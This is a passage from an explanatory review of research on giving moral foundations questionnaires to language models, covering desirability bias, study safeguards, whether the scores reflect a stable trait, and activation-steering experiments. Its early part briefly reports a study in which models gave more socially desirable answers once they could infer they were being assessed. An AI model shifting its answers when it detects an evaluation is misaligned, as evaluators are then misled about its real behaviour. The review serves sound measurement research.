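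Okada and colleagues then had the models choose between two statements that sounded about equally good. Scores still shifted significantly in only 4 of the 45 combinations of model and trait. The models' answers matched the personas' intended personalities somewhat less well in this format, but usually acceptably.

This experiment shows that models can give more socially desirable answers when told to, but not that they do so by default. Okada and colleagues cite work by Salecha and colleagues that comes closer to showing this, since models gave more desirable answers to personality questions once they could infer that they were being assessed. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from 50 models that were not told to give desirable answers. People rated 289 questionnaire items on six properties, and social desirability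 was the one most closely related to the main way the models' answers differed. None of these studies measures how many points desirability adds to a care or fairness score.

### Safeguards

In a sound study, researchers fix their analysis before collecting answers, so that they can't choose the prompt that gives the most interesting profile. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of 37 models answering Lithuanian questionnaires, fixed its analysis in advance, compared three ways of presenting the items, and tested whether the models could recite them.

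For the MFQ, the researchers would put each item in a separate conversation, include both attention checks, and reverse the answer scale in half the runs. They would report the scores for each scale order as well as the average, but omit the average for any model that fails the checks in either order. They would present each item in its published wording and in a new one, and pair each agreement statement with an opposite. They would also count refusals for each item and report the range of scores possible given the missing answers.

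They would also repeat the questionnaire with an instruction to make a good impression. If the scores hardly change, the default answers may already be the ones that make a good impression, or the model may have ignored the instruction. Pairs of equally desirable statements could help distinguish these explanations. Finally, they would compare how far the model's scores are from people's with how far the scores would be if every question got the same answer.

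This would take only 3,760 requests per model. Each of the 32 items and 15 opposites would be asked ten times in every combination of two wordings, two scale orders and two sets of instructions. Costa and colleagues used 30,000 requests per model for their personas.

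## Is there a stable moral trait behind the scores?

A study with all these safeguards could show that a model gives repeatable answers to the MFQ, but these need not come from a moral trait, meaning a lasting disposition that differs between respondents and causes their answers. The political views GPT-3.5 stated were also repeatable, but they depended on the order of the options.

### What a trait requires

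Psychologists can't observe a trait directly, so they look for its effects. People who score high on one loyalty item should tend to score high on the others. The items should sort into the same foundations in every group compared. Scores should also relate to other measures in the way the theory predicts, as care scores do to empathy. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) adds that the trait has to exist and that changes in it have to cause changes in the answers, which no statistic can establish. A long tradition of psychological theory supports that assumption for people, but there is no comparable theory for models.

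*Position* (2025), a paper that argues for tests designed specifically for AI, says that comparing models with people also requires measurement invariance, meaning that the items work the same way for both. This is doubtful for an item about pride in one's country. Researchers disagree about whether full invariance is too strict a requirement for cross-cultural comparisons, according to *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values. The MFQ often fails invariance tests among people, so a failure among models wouldn't by itself show that they lack moral traits.

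### Cognitive phantoms

Peereboom and colleagues use the term "cognitive phantoms" for traits that researchers read into a model's scores but the model may not have. Instead of the MFQ, they used the HEXACO-60, which measures six dimensions of personality, including honesty-humility, and the Dark Side of Humanity Scale, which measures traits such as sadism and psychopathy. They gave both questionnaires to 365 people from a representative British sample, and about 400 times to each of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo.

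They then used factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. People's answers to the HEXACO formed groups that mostly matched the intended dimensions. In GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, most of the groups made no sense. One consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, where agreement lowers the score, such as "I would be quite bored by a visit to an art gallery" for openness. These items have little else in common. GPT-4 Turbo gave some items the same answer in every run, which made the analysis impossible. On the dark traits, neither GPT-3.5's nor GPT-4's answers had enough in common to analyse.

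Total scores alone could hide differences in how traits correlate. In people, honesty-humility correlated with the four dark traits at between −0.33 and −0.57. GPT-4's correlations were also negative but weaker, at about −0.23. GPT-3.5's were positive, at about +0.41, so higher honesty-humility scores went with higher scores on dark traits such as sadism.

The result suggests a possible problem with the MFQ but doesn't establish one. It covers three OpenAI models that are now old, and the intended HEXACO structure also fitted people's answers poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.75. The same fault would be harder to find with the MFQ because none of its 30 scored items is reverse-scored, so answers that depend on the direction of the wording can't show up as a separate group.

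Peereboom and colleagues treat each model as a population and each run as a member drawn from it. They acknowledge that a model may instead be more like one person, in which case factor analysis can't recover a structure from its runs. They argue that honesty and sadism should correlate negatively even then. That doesn't follow, because variation within one person can go the opposite way from variation between people. For example, fast typists usually make fewer mistakes than slow ones, but a typist makes more mistakes when typing faster than usual.

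### What alpha over runs measures

Cronbach's alpha has the same problem, as an invented example shows. Four people answer three loyalty items, and one model answers them in four separate runs. The model is equally likely to answer 4 or 5 to each item. In one version of the test, the model answers each item in a new conversation. In the other, it sees its earlier answers and repeats the first one.

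| Respondents | Answers to the three items | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Four people | 1, 2, 1 / 2, 2, 3 / 4, 3, 4 / 5, 5, 4 | 0.93 |
| One model, fresh conversations | 4, 4, 4 / 4, 5, 5 / 5, 4, 5 / 5, 5, 4 | 0.00 |
| The same model, one conversation per run | 4, 4, 4 / 4, 4, 4 / 5, 5, 5 / 5, 5, 5 | 1.00 |

The exact formula for *k* items is

alpha = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total).

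For the people, alpha is high because they differ in how much they value loyalty, and those differences affect all three items. The model averages 4.5 on every item in both versions, so its apparent concern for loyalty is the same, but alpha is 0 in the first version and 1 in the second. When alpha is calculated over repeated runs of the model, it measures how much one answer influences the next.

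Andersen and Dichas asked each item in a fresh conversation and got a result similar to the middle row. When they drew simulated answers from their models' probabilities, the correlations between items fell to nearly zero. They conclude that their data can't be used to test whether a model reproduces the human correlations between foundations. The high alphas that Nunes and colleagues reported for GPT-4 are closer to the bottom row.

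### Uniform answers

*Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research* (Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5's answers from 1,000 runs of the MFQ-2 with the answers of 3,902 people from 19 countries. Even with the model's settings chosen to maximize variety, people's scores had 43 to 121 times the variance of the model's, or about 7 to 11 times the standard deviation. The correlations between foundations also differed substantially from those in the human data.

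The two findings are consistent with a stable trait. Abdurahman and colleagues compare repeated runs to repeatedly asking one participant the same question. On that view, we would expect little variance from someone with settled opinions, and we would have no reason to expect correlations across runs to match those across people. The findings do show that 1,000 runs can't replace a sample of 1,000 people.

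Park and colleagues describe a "correct answer" effect, in which a model answers a question of opinion with little or no variation, as if it had one correct answer. The effect spoiled six of the 14 psychology studies they tried to repeat with an earlier GPT-3.5 engine. In all 1,030 runs of one study, the model answered that it was impermissible to push a large man in front of a trolley to save five people, while 11% to 17% of people in two samples said it was permissible. The model gave the same answer in all 982 runs that included a description of the respondent, for example as a 50-year-old Black Christian woman with an advanced degree.

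The model's moral foundation scores were less uniform. Among the runs in which it identified as conservative, the standard deviation was only 0.25 for fairness but 0.94 for sanctity, compared with 0.87 and 1.11 among human conservatives. Uniformity therefore depends on the question, and it isn't always evidence of a conviction. When the answer options were reversed, the model's trolley verdict stayed the same, but its political identification switched sides.

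### Differences between models

Treating each model as one respondent avoids the problem of runs. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, did this with 56 models and compared them with 20,993 people on a personality questionnaire. About half of its 300 items are reverse-scored, which makes it possible to separate a trait from a habit of choosing high or low numbers. They write each answer as

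*x* = *m* + *k*(*θ* − *m*) + *b* + noise,

where *m* is the midpoint of the scale, *θ* is the trait and *b* is the habit. The sign *k* is +1 for ordinary items and −1 for reverse-scored ones. A respondent therefore averages *θ* + *b* on the ordinary items and 2*m* − *θ* + *b* on the reverse-scored ones. A stronger trait raises one average and lowers the other, but a stronger habit raises both.

On the five personality traits, the two averages correlated at −0.69 to −0.82 across people and at +0.61 to +0.81 across models. If the noise averages out and the habit is unrelated to the trait, the habit accounts for (1 + *r*)/2 of the variation, where *r* is the correlation. That is 9% to 16% in people and 81% to 90% in models. The habit was weaker in the ten proprietary models than in the open ones. In the proprietary models, it was about as strong as in the typical person on two traits and twice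 as strong on two others.

Without reverse-scored items, an MFQ foundation score combines a moral trait with a habit of rating items high or low regardless of content, and the questionnaire can't separate the two. A high alpha across models can't separate them either, because the habit makes items correlate just as a trait would. The work by Meyer and colleagues is therefore a serious objection to the claim that one model has stronger moral concerns overall than another. It is a weaker objection to comparisons of the gap between individualizing and binding scores, because subtracting one score from the other removes most of the habit's effect.

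The default scores that Costa and colleagues collected allow a rough check. If the habit caused most of the differences between assistants, scores on all five foundations should rise and fall together. The table shows the correlations between foundations for 14 of the 15 assistants and for the Norwegian respondents. It leaves out Claude Sonnet 4.5 because of its doubtful profile.

| Foundations | 14 assistants | 1,282 Norwegians |
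|---|---|---|
| Care with fairness | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Binding foundations with each other | 0.73 to 0.87 | 0.64 to 0.67 |
| Individualizing with binding | −0.16 to 0.27 | 0.08 to 0.37 |

The assistants' scores fall into the same two clusters as people's, and a general tendency to choose high or low numbers can't explain this. The pattern is much the same when Sonnet 4.5 is included. Kirgis's vignette ratings show the same clustering for the binding foundations, but not for care and fairness. The evidence is weak, because the 14 assistants come from only six companies and so aren't independent respondents, and with so few of them a correlation of 0.59 is barely significant.

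The binding scores could also vary together for a reason that has little to do with morality. Several binding items mention one's country, one's family or God, and models may differ in how readily they answer as if they had such attachments. Plisiecki and colleagues found a broad difference of this kind among 50 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. A single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation in models' scores on 45 questionnaires, including the MFQ. Models at one end more readily claimed feelings and bodily experiences, and those at the other end preferred socially desirable answers. Even the closely related GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro were far apart on this dimension. Plisiecki and colleagues also found two factors in the MFQ answers of 34 models. These could be the individualizing and binding clusters, or they could reflect other differences between items, such as the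 relevance and agreement formats.

### Foundations inside the models

Questionnaire answers are only a model's output. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* looks for the moral foundations in the processing that produces that output. The study covers 14 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, in matched base and post-trained versions.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers representing the text up to that point. The researchers expanded the Moral Foundations Vignettes to about 200 scenarios per foundation and recorded these lists for each scenario. They averaged the lists for one foundation, then subtracted the average for a contrasting set, such as breaches of social convention. The result is a direction in the model's internal activity, which they could compare with the model's activity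 on other text.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all seven base models and for all five foundations, posts about a foundation tended to lie further along its direction than comparison posts. The differences ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations and were generally largest for authority and smallest for loyalty. At the low end, the two sets of posts overlap almost completely, even though these figures come from whichever layer separated them best. Still, a consistent result in base models means that training on ordinary text is enough to produce the distinctions. The paper also cites work by Karami and colleagues, who could distinguish the foundations using models' internal activity, especially in the middle layers.

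These directions existed before post-training, which then changed them. It made care more distinct in Llama 3.1 8B and sanctity in Mistral 7B, but made all five foundations less distinct in Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers also used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activity into narrower features. In the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, care split into separate features for physical suffering and emotional distress. In both Llama models they examined this way, the features most closely aligned with the foundations peaked in layers 15 to 19.

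This doesn't show that a model values loyalty, because a direction that separates posts about loyalty from other posts may only mark their subject. The researchers therefore tried activation steering with these directions. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the MFQ-2 score for that foundation rose steadily as they added more of the direction and fell as they subtracted it. Adding the ten features closest to a foundation had similar or stronger effects in the four models where they tried this. Steering also moved answers about values and political ideology as the theory predicts.

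This is the best evidence that something inside a model corresponds to the foundations and affects its answers. But the 68 successes concern only the foundation that the researchers were steering, so they don't show that the other scores stayed the same. They also don't show that the direction determines the model's unsteered score. Strong steering towards loyalty could change a model's answers even if its usual answers to the loyalty items depended mostly on something else.

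### Pushing Gemma towards loyalty

The Norwegian study shows how unselective steering can be. Besides their loyalty–betrayal direction, Andersen and Dichas made a direction for each of the two clusters, again from a single pair of sentences. The table gives Gemma 4 E4B's scores, which can range from 6 to 36.

| Direction | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
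| None | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 |
| Towards loyalty | 27.0 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 30.6 |
| Towards betrayal | 29.9 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 |
| Individualizing | 28.6 | 32.9 | 30.7 | 30.5 | 31.6 |
| Binding | 17.1 | 22.9 | 22.1 | 21.5 | 23.2 |

Steering Gemma along the loyalty direction didn't make it answer like a Norwegian who values loyalty more than average. It raised loyalty by 5.7 points, but it also raised authority by 8.4 and sanctity by 5.9. Some increase in authority and sanctity is realistic, since people who value loyalty tend to value those too. Based on the Norwegian correlations, a person 5.7 points above average on loyalty should be about 3.7 points above average on authority and 4.0 on sanctity. That person should also be slightly above average on care and fairness, but Gemma's scores on both fell by nearly 8 points.

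The effects of the other directions matched their names even less. If the effect were symmetrical, pushing towards betrayal would have lowered loyalty by about 5.7 points, but loyalty rose by 1.0. The individualizing direction lowered care and raised all three binding scores, while the binding direction lowered those three scores. In the two Qwen3 models, pushing towards loyalty or betrayal made the five foundation scores almost identical.

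The method was probably too crude to settle whether the foundations are separable. A single pair of sentences differs in much besides loyalty, including how pleasant they are. Andersen and Dichas always intervened at layer 15 of Gemma's 42 layers, and they chose the strength of the intervention by testing a different model. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* averaged over hundreds of scenarios and chose the best layer for each model. Applying that procedure to Gemma and reporting all five scores each time would show whether the overlap comes from the method or the model.

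### What a score could mean

Suppose a model scores 1.5 on loyalty, well below most people. If the score reflects a trait, the model should also be lenient about betrayal in concrete cases, whatever the language or the wording of the instructions. Shao and colleagues found lasting differences of some kind among their nine models. A program given a model's answers to seven questionnaires could identify the model more than 80% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. A program trained on answers in one of the study's two languages could often identify the models from answers in the other. But MFQ scores changed the most of the seven when the researchers reworded the instructions. The evidence that MFQ scores predict concrete judgments is also weak.

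The score might instead summarize what people have written about morality. If so, base models should already contain the associations between foundations, and a model should be able to produce many different profiles on request. Both predictions are largely true. But this doesn't explain why a model scores 1.5 on loyalty. The text includes the views of people who score 1.5 and of people who score 4, so something else must determine which of those views the model expresses.

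A prompt could do the selecting by calling up a character. If so, the score should stay steady under one prompt and change under another, and the default answers would belong to the assistant character that post-training created. Qwen3-8B fits this account well, since it passed the attention checks in both scale orders only with the Norwegian persona. Andersen and Dichas conclude that, for some models, the questionnaire doesn't measure anything stable until the prompt asks the model to play a respondent.

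Personas change a model's scores, but this doesn't rule out a stable moral trait, since people can also answer the questionnaire as somebody else. A person can stop pretending, though, whereas telling a model to answer as itself is another prompt. If the assistant character appeared under nearly every prompt and behaved consistently, it would differ little from a trait in practice.

Shao and colleagues are more cautious and call the profiles "behavioural signatures", regular patterns of output with no human-like trait behind them. This view implies only that the same model will give similar answers under the same conditions. That is enough to detect that an update has changed a model, but a user can't infer from a loyalty score of 1.5 whether the model will give bad advice about a family quarrel.

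The character reading, unlike the signature reading, predicts that changing the persona will change a model's concrete judgments along with its MFQ scores, because the prompt calls up a character with moral views. In the study of simulated chief executives, the MFQ scores hardly predicted the judgments, so at least in that model, the character's moral views didn't seem to extend far beyond the questionnaire.
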